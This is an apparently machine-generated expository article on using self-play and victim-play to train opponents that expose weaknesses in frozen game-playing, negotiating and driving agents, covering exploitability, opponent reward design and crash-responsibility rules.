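# Self-play opponent generation for stress-testing deployed agents

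## What self-play is and why a strong agent can still lose

Self-play opponent generation is a way of testing software agents that deal with other parties, such as an agent that haggles over a price, places orders on an exchange or answers a customer's complaint. The tester takes the finished agent, fixes its parameters, and trains a second agent to score as high as it can against the first. If the second agent finds a way to win, a person or a rival firm's software might find it too. The method needs no records of human play, since the opponent learns from the games it plays. It grew out of research on board games, poker and video games, where programs that had taught themselves to play very well still had weaknesses that an opponent trained against them could exploit.

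### Agents, games and self-play

An *agent* is a program that observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Its *policy*, which game theorists call a strategy, assigns a probability to each available action based on what the agent has observed. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the expected total reward. A *game* consists of two or more agents, called players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of strategies. In a test, the *tested agent* (many papers call it the victim) is the one whose weaknesses the tester is looking for, and the *opponent* is an agent generated to expose them. The tested agent's *real counterparts* are the people, firms and programs it will meet in use.

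In a *zero-sum* game, the payoffs always add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Chess and two-player poker are zero-sum. All other games are *general-sum*. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates game theory with the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is general-sum. Two prisoners each choose to confess or to lie. If both lie, each serves two years, and if both confess, each serves seven. If only one confesses, the confessor serves one year and the liar serves eight. The prisoners can both do well or both do badly, as can a buyer and a seller, depending on whether their sale goes through.

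*Self-play* is learning by playing against copies or earlier versions of oneself. Its appeal is that the opponents improve along with the learner, and a copy is always about the right strength. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains that learning stops against a much weaker opponent because the learner wins almost regardless of what it does, so small changes to its policy make no visible difference to the result.

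The best-known demonstration of self-play is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with the rules of chess, shogi and Go and no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the training loop. A neural network with random initial parameters plays both sides of a game, choosing moves with a search guided by its own estimates. Once the game has been scored under the rules as a win, draw or loss, training adjusts the network to better predict that result and the moves the search preferred. The updated network then plays the next games. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training on some 5,000 specialised chips. The fully trained program lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish.

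Self-play training now needs much less compute. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online strategy game in which two armies search for each other's base on a partly hidden map. The agent played only against its current self, and its only reward came from winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games on the public ladder, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. This record is excellent against the people who happened to play it, but it does not measure how the agent would fare against someone who had a frozen copy and a week to practise on it.

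### Equilibrium, best response and exploitability

A *best response* to a fixed strategy is a strategy that earns the most against it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least a certain average payoff, called the *value of the game*, against any opponent.

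*Exploitability* is how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. Write $u(\pi,\sigma)$ for the average payoff of the tested agent when it plays strategy $\pi$ and its opponent plays $\sigma$, and $v^*$ for the value of the game to the tested agent. Then

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma).$$

The minimum is reached against the opponent who does the most damage, who in a zero-sum game is also the opponent who earns the most. So exploitability is also the amount a best response earns above the value of the game to the opponent. In a symmetric game, where both players have the same options, that value is zero and exploitability equals the best response's earnings. When the two seats differ, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, have the agent play each seat in turn and average its shortfall over the two. The values of the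 seats cancel, so the result can be computed without knowing the value of the game.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to do by hand. Suppose a win pays 1, a loss costs 1 and a draw pays nothing, and take an agent that plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Against its own copy it averages 0, because neither side has any advantage over the other. Against an opponent that always makes the same choice, the picture changes:

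| Opponent always plays | It wins | It loses | Its average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% (against scissors) | 25% (against paper) | 0 |
| Paper | 50% (against rock) | 25% (against scissors) | +0.25 |
| Scissors | 25% (against paper) | 50% (against rock) | −0.25 |

A mixture of the three choices scores a weighted average of the values in the last column, so no strategy scores higher than always playing paper. The agent's exploitability is therefore 0.25 per round, which its self-play record of exactly zero did not reveal.

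A flawless opponent would not have revealed the weakness either. The equilibrium strategy in this game is to play each option a third of the time, which averages 0 against every opponent, including an agent that only plays rock. It protects its player but does not exploit the opponent's mistakes. Timbers and colleagues measured the same effect in Leduc poker, a small version of poker. A program very close to equilibrium played a poorly trained agent and won about 30% of what a best response would have won. A tester who has only strong programs may therefore badly underestimate a weakness.

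In full-sized poker, programs that are closely matched against each other can still lose heavily to an opponent built to exploit them. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, examined entrants to the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Fewer than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger forced bet) separated the top three programs of 2016 in each of their matches with one another. A program that immediately folds every hand loses 750 thousandths. Lisý and Bowling built a simple opponent with access to each program's strategy. It works out from the program's bets how likely each possible hand is, then looks one action ahead and assumes that nobody bets again afterwards. With 97.5% confidence, each of the four programs they tested, including the second- and third-placed finishers of 2016, could lose more than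 3,180 thousandths per hand against its worst possible opponent, more than four times what it would lose by folding every hand. The third-placed program lost the least to the simple opponent, although it had lost to the second-placed program in direct play.

### Why self-play does not close the gap by itself

Self-play trains each new version of an agent to beat the last. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that expecting this to expose such weaknesses assumes that if version 10 beats version 9, it also beats versions 1 to 8. Games with this property are *transitive*. In a *non-transitive* game, A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Ratings cannot predict all three results, because each agent would need a higher rating than the one it beats, which is impossible in a cycle.

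Suppose the rock-heavy agent above trains by self-play, and each version switches to the best response against its predecessor. The next version always plays paper, the one after it always plays scissors, then comes rock, then paper again. Every version beats the one before, so the training log shows steady progress. But an agent that always plays paper loses a full point every round to scissors, which makes it four times as exploitable as the agent that training began with. To guard against this kind of problem, Gavin and Bronz (2026) kept a stock of old opponents in the training when they trained drones to chase and evade one another. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes self-play as prone to overfitting to one opponent and forgetting how to beat past versions.

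Such cycles also occur in complex games. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, each beating the next and the last beating the first. The strategies in these cycles are weak ones that no sensible person would play, and Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesize that cycles thin out at high skill levels, where skill decides most games. If they are right, cycles are less of a risk to a strong agent that faces only players who are strong in the ordinary sense, but a tester's opponent need not be one of them.

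*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gives a clear example from a simulated contest in which one robot must run past another. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. A blocker trained against that runner stopped it in 86%, without ever standing up. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the blocker trained against it in 99% of games but lost to the ordinary blocker in 78%. Which runner is better depends on the blocker, even in a contest that seems to be a test of athletic skill alone.

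Self-play has theoretical guarantees, but their conditions limit them so much that they give little assurance here. One central guarantee, summarised by Czempin and Gleave (2022) in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, is that self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium if learning converges to a best response. In practice, learning may cycle or settle in a local optimum, where every small change to the policy makes it worse although a large one would help. The network may also be unable to represent the best strategy. Later results relax some requirements and add others. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, give the first convergence proof of its kind for policy-gradient learning, the family of methods behind the Generals.io agent. The proof covers only two-player zero-sum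 games. It applies to the best version reached during training, which may not be the last, and to a regularised equilibrium, which is the solution of a slightly altered problem.

A game can also be too large for self-play to cover. No-limit Texas hold'em for two players has about $10^{160}$ decision points. A simulator running 40 million turns a second, roughly the speed Straka and colleagues report for theirs on one processor, would play about $10^{15}$ turns in a year. A network trained on those turns has to extrapolate nearly everywhere, and an opponent can learn to steer play to where the extrapolation is wrong. This happened to an AlphaZero-style Go agent in experiments by Timbers and colleagues.

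Plain self-play is still a reasonable way to train agents despite these weaknesses. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) reports exact exploitability in five games over more than 7,000 training runs. Specialised algorithms designed to fix self-play's failings did not outperform generic policy-gradient methods. This is good evidence against using elaborate training schemes by default. However, the comparison only ranks the methods against one another, and agents trained with the best one can still be quite exploitable.

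The case for self-play is also strongest in zero-sum games. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a different setup, in which a challenger sets tasks for a solver. It shows that a sufficiently capable challenger has strategies that serve its own reward but teach the solver nothing useful, so progress stops. Exploitability is also harder to interpret outside zero-sum games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the amount a player could gain by switching to a best response, averaged over the players. For two-player zero-sum games, this agrees with the seat-averaged figure above. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it does not measure harm. If both prisoners had planned to lie, one who confesses instead shortens his own sentence by one year and adds six to the other's. Gleave and colleagues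 kept to zero-sum games for a related reason, which is that even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity like driving.

### Training an agent and testing one

Self-play training and the testing of a finished agent are easy to confuse because they use much the same machinery. In self-play training, both sides keep changing and the developer wants one strong agent at the end, whereas in a test the agent stays frozen and the tester wants opponents that can beat it. Training an opponent only on games against a frozen agent is called *victim-play*. Because the frozen agent is effectively part of the environment, ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning can search for a best response to it. Gleave and colleagues found opponents that reliably beat their robots using less than 3% of the training steps that had gone into the robots. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality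 Diversity* (2026) points out that self-play looks for the most robust solution, not for all the ways to beat a given opponent. A tester who wants to find more than one weakness therefore needs several opponents, and usually trains a population of them.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple form of the test, which fixes a trained policy, trains an exploiter against it until the exploiter stops improving, and uses the exploiter's success rate to estimate exploitability. A policy trained without an opponent was easier to exploit than almost all of the policies trained in two-player games, so competitive training did add some robustness. In the strict sense, exploitability is how much the exploiter earns above the value of the game, so a 50% success rate in an evenly balanced game without draws corresponds to an exploitability of zero.

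A trained opponent yields only a *lower bound* on exploitability because, as Lisý and Bowling explain, an opponent that plays a legal strategy cannot win more on average than the worst-case opponent would. If the opponent averages 0.1 a round above the value of the game, exploitability is at least 0.1 and may be far higher. The bound holds for the true average, so a result from a limited number of games needs a confidence interval. It also requires that the opponent have no information a player could not have. Timbers and colleagues gave their opponent access to the tested agent's strategy, which a best response uses by definition, but made sure it had no access to the hidden cards.

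The gap between the bound and the true value depends on the search. Lisý and Bowling ran their opponent against one poker program with only four options: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. The opponent lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, although an exact best response under the same restriction would have won 90 thousandths. With 56 bet sizes in the last two betting rounds, the same method won 2,403 thousandths. A tester who stopped after the first run would have had no evidence of weakness in a program that could lose more than two big blinds per hand.

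Exploitability also leaves out how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable because a best response beats them every time. They suggest also measuring how much training the opponent needed, which would distinguish the two. This measure needs care, because an opponent may fail to learn even when the agent has weaknesses. Their own opponent learned to beat an early version of an AlphaZero-style chess agent but failed against versions with at least twice as much training. They attribute the failure to the opponent never winning a game by chance, which left it with nothing to learn from. The fully trained agent was probably not playing perfectly, since it could not beat the stronger settings of Stockfish.

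## Deciding what the opponent may do and what it is paid for

Before training an opponent, the tester has to specify what actions the opponent can take, what it can observe, how much access it has to the tested agent, how much compute it may use, which outcomes count as failures, and what it is rewarded for. In a zero-sum game, the tester can reward the opponent for winning. In general-sum games such as sales, negotiations and service calls, a badly chosen reward can produce an opponent that sabotages every game and reveals nothing about the agent.

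### Actions and observations

The opponent is usually allowed to do only what a real counterpart could do. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a trader, who can send orders that appear in the tested agent's data feed but cannot change what the feed shows about other people's orders. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) followed this rule in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, where the opponents they used to attack KataGo, then the strongest public Go program, could only place stones or pass. They criticise another attack on KataGo that added two moves of the attacker's choosing to the board, partly because anyone who could force moves on a program could make it resign.

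Leaving out an action that real counterparts have can hide a weakness. Czempin and Gleave attacked agents in a simple two-player game where only one player knows which of two landmarks is the target. The attack worked only after they added a channel through which the players could send each other one of 50 tokens, even though the tokens had no effect on movement or scoring. A tester who reduces a bargaining agent's conversations to a list of prices may remove the channel through which someone could beat it.

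The opponent should also observe only what its real counterpart could. A buyer knows what the good is worth to him and which offers have been made, but he does not know the seller's cost. Some training schemes give the opponent more information. *ARC* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2021) lets an adversarial lead car observe the pedal action of the car behind it, which no real driver could do. This does little harm when the aim is to train the following car to be more robust, but in a test it would exaggerate what a real driver could achieve.

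An opponent with a restricted view can still learn to attack, though learning is harder. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studied contests between teams in which the attackers saw only part of the field. It attributes partial views to noise or obstruction, distance, and rules that keep information private, as in poker and financial markets. The method trains a separate policy for each number of enemy agents in view and switches between these policies during play. In two team games, it did better than ordinary victim-play under the same restrictions.

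### Access to the tested agent

At the lowest level of access, the opponent sees only the agent's answers during play. At the next level, the tester can also give the agent's network any input, including situations that have not come up in play, and read the output. At the highest level, the tester has the network's weights. Papers use the names for these levels inconsistently. Gleave and colleagues use "black-box" for training against a frozen agent without its weights, Czempin and Gleave call the same arrangement "grey-box", and Wang and colleagues use "grey-box" for querying the network. A test record should therefore describe what access was given, not just name the level.

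Queries are useful because they let the opponent plan. The Go opponents chose their moves by searching ahead, using KataGo's network to predict its replies. In one set of games, KataGo also searched a little, examining eight positions per move. An opponent that simulated this search exactly won 88% of the games, compared with 15% when it assumed KataGo would play its network's immediate choice. Exact simulation multiplies the opponent's computation by the size of KataGo's search, so the total soon becomes large.

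A tester who has the agent's weights can calculate directly how a small change in the opponent's behaviour would change the agent's response. *ARC* needs the weights because a single training signal updates both cars. The attacks on the robots and on KataGo succeeded without them.

A developer testing its own agent can grant the opponent any level of access, and a search with more access will usually find more weaknesses. Finding a weakness this way shows that it exists, but is weaker evidence that an outsider would find it. But outsiders may have more access than the developer expects. Wang and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a copy of a commercial or open-source program can query it. Their opponent also beat other superhuman Go programs that it had never trained against.

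### Computing and the definition of failure

Wang and colleagues judge an opponent by its training compute as well as its win rate. Otherwise, training a better Go player than KataGo would count as a successful attack. Their first opponent used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, and a later one, which also beat KataGo when KataGo used search, took less than 14%. Both opponents lost to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily, which suggests that they were exploiting a particular flaw in KataGo. For a bargaining agent, the equivalent check is to have the opponent negotiate with other sellers. If it gets a low price from all of them, it may simply be a good negotiator.

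Training an adversary for too few episodes can make an unsafe agent look safe. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) trained a lead car to make the car behind run into it. For one of the two controllers they tested, in one speed range, the first collision came on average in episode 2,451 of 2,500. If training had stopped at 2,400 episodes, that controller would probably have looked safe at those speeds.

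The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. The first Go opponent won by luring KataGo into passing early, which ended the game in a position that the scoring rules awarded to the opponent. The loss counted because KataGo had been trained under those rules, but it might not have been a loss under different ones. For a seller agent, a failure might be a sale below cost, a lost deal that both sides wanted, or a profit well below what another seller would have made. The tester adds *validity constraints*, conditions the opponent's behaviour must meet for a failure it causes to count. When the agents communicate in language, a person or program has to read the conversation to apply these constraints.

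### One sale under three rewards

Suppose the tested agent is selling a good that costs it 60, and the opponent is a buyer who values the good at 100. At a price $p$, the seller earns $p-60$ and the buyer gains $100-p$, so both gain at any price between 60 and 100. Without a deal, both get nothing.

The seller has two flaws. It concedes too easily, so a stubborn buyer can push the price down to 65. It also ends the talks whenever a buyer mentions a cheaper rival. A competent reference seller would get 80 from the same buyer in both cases and earn 20. The table gives the buyer's reward for three ways of behaving under three reward rules.

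| Buyer's behaviour | Tested seller earns | Reference seller earns | Buyer paid to minimise seller's profit | Buyer paid its own surplus | Buyer paid by regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Haggles stubbornly | 5 | 20 | −5 | 35 | 15 |
| Mentions a cheaper rival | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A buyer rewarded for minimising the seller's profit would rather refuse a deal than haggle, because even a bad deal earns the seller 5. Its refusals show only that the seller earns nothing without a sale. This reward is useful only for testing whether the seller can be talked into a price below 60, which the buyer would try to do because it gets a higher reward when the seller takes a loss than when there is no deal.

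A buyer rewarded for its own surplus haggles the price down to 65, which exposes the first flaw. It never exposes the second, because it would lose a gain of 35 by mentioning a rival. A buyer rewarded for regret, the reference seller's profit minus the tested seller's, gets nothing for refusing but is rewarded for exposing either flaw. It prefers to expose the second because that flaw reduces the seller's profit more.

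### Self-sabotage and own-payoff rewards

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call behaviour like the refusing buyer's *self-sabotage*. An agent acts against its own interests in the game because its training objective differs from them. In their example game, two players collect coins and both score if their coins match in colour. An opponent trained to minimise its partner's score learned to collect no coins. All seven tested agents scored 0 against it, although their scores in training had ranged from 0 to 0.98, so a tester could not have used these results to tell the best agent from the worst.

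The simplest remedy is to reward the opponent for what a real counterpart would gain. This requires training only one new agent, and in a sale it produces a recognisable hard bargainer. However, the tester must estimate the counterpart's payoff and may get it wrong. A customer who wants a refund may care more about the time it takes than about the last few pounds, and an opponent rewarded only for money will look for the wrong weaknesses.

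An opponent rewarded only for its own payoff also has no incentive to expose weaknesses that hurt both sides, such as the seller's habit of walking away. In a fully cooperative game, where the players share one reward, every weakness hurts both sides. Lauffer and colleagues observe that self-play in such games avoids a partner's weaknesses and leaves agents brittle. Nor does this reward represent people who accept a loss to harm others, such as a rival firm that ties up a seller with negotiations it doesn't intend to finish. This omission matters because, as Czempin and Gleave note, agents trained in games where both sides can gain may have learned to cooperate in ways that others can exploit.

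### Paying by regret

Write $u(\pi,\sigma)$ for what the tested agent $\pi$ earns against an opponent $\sigma$, as before, and $u(\rho,\sigma)$ for what a reference agent $\rho$ earns against the same opponent. Then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = u(\rho,\sigma) - u(\pi,\sigma).$$

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used this reward to generate training tasks such as mazes. A maze designer rewarded for minimising the learner's score can maximise its reward by walling off the goal. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second learner and rewards the designer for how much the second learner outscores the first. Both learners score zero in an impossible maze, so the designer gets no reward for one and has to find mazes that the second learner can solve and the first cannot. In a test, the frozen agent replaces the first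 learner, and the tester trains the opponent and the second learner, which serves as the reference.

Training the reference takes the most work, and its quality limits what the test can find. If the reference seller also settles for 65, the regret is 0 and the test misses the flaw. To estimate regret during training, Dennis and colleagues subtract the first learner's average score from the second learner's best score over several attempts, which they found less noisy. But if scores vary between attempts, this formula gives a positive regret even for two identical agents, so a tester reporting a result should compare averages.

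A further problem arises when the adversary is another player, which, unlike a maze, can treat the two learners differently. Lauffer and colleagues warn that an opponent rewarded for regret can learn to sabotage the game only when playing with the tested agent. For example, the buyer might pay 95 to any seller who opens with a certain odd phrase and refuse everyone else. A reference seller trained alongside this buyer would learn the phrase and earn 35. The regret would also be 35, although the tested seller had done nothing wrong. One check is to run the buyer against a competent seller that took no part in the training. If that seller gets no deal either, the regret probably comes from a private signal.

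### Requiring the opponent to be rational

Lauffer and colleagues propose keeping the adversarial goal but restricting the opponent to *rational* strategies, meaning those that are a best response to at least one strategy its partner might play. Their algorithm, Rational Policy Gradient, does this with an extra agent called the *manipulator*. The opponent trains with the manipulator in place of the tested agent and tries only to maximise its own reward. The manipulator works out how its play will change what the opponent learns next, and adjusts it so that the opponent will do badly with the tested agent. The opponent also trains a little with the tested agent itself, so that a low score does not come merely from meeting an unfamiliar partner. After training, the tester discards the manipulator.

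They tried this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup together. An agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself in a cramped kitchen scored 4.6 with the rational opponent. The agent relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise. The opponent went anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to move and they served little soup. A new partner could easily go anticlockwise too, so the flaw is worth knowing about.

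Requiring the opponent to be rational seems to work better when it is also rewarded for regret. In the coin game, an agent trained by self-play averaged 0.96 against a rational opponent that minimised its score, but only 0.16 against a rational opponent rewarded for regret. Lauffer and colleagues report that both opponents found weaknesses, but only the one rewarded for regret did so consistently.

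The method takes a lot of computation. Adding a manipulator for each agent made it about three times slower to train sets of diverse agents. The calculation is also noisy, so it needs large batches of games. There is no proof that the opponents the method produces are rational.

The requirement still allows aggression. In the game of chicken, where each player can back down or risk a disaster for both, the rational opponent always takes the aggressive option. In the sale, it even allows the buyer who refuses every deal, since refusing is a best response to a seller who never asks for less than 110. To exclude that buyer, a tester could consider only sellers who would accept some price below 100, or reward the buyer by regret, which gives no reward for refusing.

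Requiring the opponent to be rational also rules out mistakes that real people make. In one small game that Lauffer and colleagues analyse, the partner has one option that always earns both players 1, and two others that earn both players either 0.9 or 0, depending on what the tested agent does. Only the first is rational. A careless partner who chose one of the others could leave the tested agent with 0, and testing with a rational opponent would never reveal this.

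### Counting only the failures the agent could have prevented

Researchers who test self-driving cars have the same problem with crashes, because a car that swerves at the last moment can hit even a perfect driver. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained an adversarial car to cause collisions. Kuutti and colleagues (2020) object that this car had no constraints and that, in the published examples, it came up fast from behind and would have been at fault on a real road. *Adversarial Driving Behavior Generation Incorporating Human Risk Cognition for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023) found that an overly hostile opponent suggests weaknesses that are not real, while an overly cautious one misses real ones. Whether an opponent resembles real drivers needs a separate check.

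The simplest rule limits how the opponent can move. In the 2020 study, the adversary always drove in front, stayed within a set speed range, and could brake at no more than 6 m/s². Over 100,000 simulated episodes, it caused 11,243 collisions. All but 16 involved a controller trained to imitate an expert driver, and the other 16 involved one trained by reinforcement learning. Ten-hour tests with scripted traffic had recorded no collisions for either controller and had made the imitating one look safer. Limits like these take almost no effort to impose, but relying on them means assuming that every crash within them was preventable, without examining each one.

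Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, check each crash by replaying it. They keep the adversary's path fixed and replace the tested car's response with that of a simulated careful and competent driver, a standard from a United Nations regulation. The crash counts only if the simulated driver avoids it. Of the crashes from their generator, 88.7% counted, compared with 7.3% to 44.8% for three other generators. A raw crash total from any of those three would consist mostly of crashes that the simulated driver also failed to avoid, which provide little evidence about the tested car.

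This rule is a form of regret, so it depends on the reference in the same way. If a driver scores 1 for avoiding the crash and 0 for crashing, a crash counts exactly when the regret is 1. With two other driver models, the share of crashes that counted was 79.7% and 97.1%, and only 73.8% of the crashes counted under all three models. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) likewise found that the estimate depends strongly on the choice of driver model. Xiao and colleagues' main reference model can brake but not steer, so the rule can leave out a crash that a competent driver would have steered around. At roundabouts, the share of crashes that counted fell to 57.5%.

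Rules based on distance take less computation, but they can give conflicting results. *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2019) treats a collision as unavoidable if a pedestrian steps out within 12 m of a car travelling at 30 km/h. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a collision as avoidable if the space ahead exceeded $v^2/(2a)+1.5$ metres, with $a=6.5$ m/s², which comes to about 7 m at 30 km/h. It also counts a collision as avoidable if there was at least 5 m of space to the side. If a pedestrian steps out 9 m ahead of a car at that speed, the collision is unavoidable under the 2019 rule but a failure of the car under the 2026 one. Even under this looser rule, only about 40% of the collisions in one set-up were avoidable. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) instead checks whether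 the car's sensors had detected the other party for at least 90% of the last three seconds.

A tester can apply a responsibility rule after the search or build it into the reward. Xiao and colleagues reward the opponent for closing in and colliding, with no term for responsibility, and sort the crashes afterwards during replay. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) puts a responsibility rule into the reward, which steers the search towards crashes where the tested car behaved improperly. This saves the effort otherwise wasted on crashes that will not count, but it also rewards the opponent for finding cases that the rule misjudges, so someone should examine a sample of the failures by hand.

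The tester can sort a seller's lost deals in the same way, counting only those that a competent reference seller would have closed. Replaying the other car's path unchanged is reasonable for a few seconds of driving, but a buyer's next offer depends on what the seller has just said. The tester therefore has to run new negotiations between the opponent and the reference seller, with enough repetitions to distinguish a real difference from luck.

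## Training one opponent against a frozen agent

A frozen agent is, as noted earlier, effectively part of its opponent's environment. Gleave and colleagues express this mathematically. Suppose that in state $s$ the opponent takes action $a$, the tested agent takes action $b$ with probability $\pi(b\mid s)$, and the two actions lead to the next state $s'$ with probability $T(s'\mid s,a,b)$. If $\pi$ never changes, the opponent faces fixed odds:

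$$T_\pi(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

The opponent has no access to $\pi$, so it can't calculate these probabilities, but it can learn from experience which actions lead to reward, as it would in a maze. The state has to include whatever the tested agent keeps in memory, such as the earlier turns of a conversation.

Gleave and colleagues also consider a frozen agent a realistic target. Developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

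### The procedure

A full run, modelled on the attack that Wang and colleagues made on the Go program KataGo, goes as follows:

1. Freeze the tested agent's parameters and any settings that affect its choices, such as how far it searches ahead.
2. Give the opponent a network with random parameters.
3. Play a batch of games between the two, recording the moves and the results.
4. Update the opponent's network using only the turns on which the opponent moved.
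5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the opponent wins more than a set share of its games, then switch to a stronger version of the tested agent.
6. Stop when the opponent has trained against the version that will go into use and has stopped improving. Measure its win rate in new games.

Step 4 matters because this kind of training teaches a network to predict good moves from recorded games. If the record included the tested agent's turns, the opponent would learn to imitate the agent as well as to beat it.

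It can be hard to tell when an opponent has trained long enough. Gleave and colleagues stopped at 20 million steps because training longer helped little. The stronger of the two KataGo opponents trained for 545 million steps. After 220 million, it consistently beat KataGo without search but won almost no games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. It struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps, so a tester who stopped halfway would have concluded that search protects KataGo.

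Long training can also make an opponent effective against fewer versions of the agent. As the other KataGo opponent specialised in the latest network, its win rate against an earlier network fell to about 22%. Saving copies of the opponent during training is therefore worthwhile, particularly if several versions of the agent are in use. Training results also depend partly on luck. Gleave and colleagues trained five opponents against each robot, from different random starting points, and used the best. Anyone who does this should test the best opponent in fresh games, since part of its lead over the other four may be chance.

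### Random parameters and rising difficulty

An opponent can start from random parameters or from a copy of the tested agent, which might shorten training. Wang and colleagues could not copy KataGo because they had ruled out access to its weights, but they also saw an advantage in random parameters. A copy may only develop into a slightly better Go player, while a random network has to explore and may find something that no good player would try. Gleave and colleagues similarly argue that self-play may have settled in a local optimum, and that an opponent with random parameters probably starts far from it.

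An opponent that starts as a random network loses nearly every game against a strong agent. The failed chess attack by Timbers and colleagues shows what can happen when an opponent has no wins to learn from. KataGo's training method, which Wang and colleagues reused, reduces the problem because the network also learns to predict the other player's next move and who will own each point on the board, and it can learn both from games it loses. As another remedy, Timbers and colleagues suggest first training the opponent's network on the results of games that the tested agent plays against itself.

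Wang and colleagues relied mainly on a curriculum, a series of increasingly strong versions of KataGo. They could build one because the project publishes networks from its entire training history, and they could also vary KataGo's search budget. This budget is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. One opponent faced six networks without search, starting with one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and advanced each time its win rate passed 50%. The other went through 28 stages, playing eleven networks without search, the earliest of them very small, and then the latest network with search, starting at 2 visits and doubling up to 131,072. Once KataGo was searching, the opponent had to win 75% of its games to advance.

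The later stages took a lot of computing because the tester had to run KataGo's search in every training game. Training this opponent took 14% as much computing as training KataGo, although the opponent played less than 2% as many games.

The curriculum's easy stages seem to have helped mainly by giving the opponent some wins to learn from. The opponent did not find one flaw early and exploit it throughout, since attacks that beat the earliest network did poorly against later ones, and the finished opponent did poorly against the earliest network. A win against an old checkpoint is therefore little evidence about the current agent.

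To use this method, a developer must save checkpoints while training the agent. A tester who has only the finished product can still vary its settings. Timbers and colleagues built their curriculum by varying only the search budget.

### Attacks on simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues tested robots in four simulated contests. The robots had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps against random earlier versions of their opponents. Training an opponent against one of them took about eight hours on four processor cores. The opponent received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

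The blocker described earlier beat a runner without standing up, and the goalkeeper trained for a penalty shoot-out also stayed on the ground. In sumo wrestling, a robot loses if it falls over, so the opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three wrestlers tested fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the kneeling opponent won 62% and 45% of bouts, less than the best conventional opponents did. Victim-play does not always do better than a good conventional opponent, so a tester should run both.

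The attack did much worse when four-legged robots wrestled. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because they thought an agent is easier to confuse when it observes more things the opponent controls. A wrestler receives 24 numbers describing the joints of a humanoid opponent and 15 for a four-legged one. But the two bodies also differ in how they move and balance, so this comparison only weakly supports the explanation.

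After the researchers trained the runner further against the blocker that had beaten it, the blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A new round of victim-play then produced another blocker that won at least as often as the original, this time by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

### Opponents with a partial view

The robots could see each other's positions throughout. Ma and colleagues studied opponents that could not always see the agents they faced. In their simulated chases, the tested agents were a team of predators and the opponents were faster prey. Their method trains a separate policy for each number of predators the prey can see.

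Some of these views are rare. In one setup with three predators, the prey saw all three 65% of the time and none 4% of the time, so the policy for an empty view had little experience to learn from. The method therefore shares experience among the policies. A policy is more likely to receive a piece of experience if it has little data of its own and the experience comes from a similar view.

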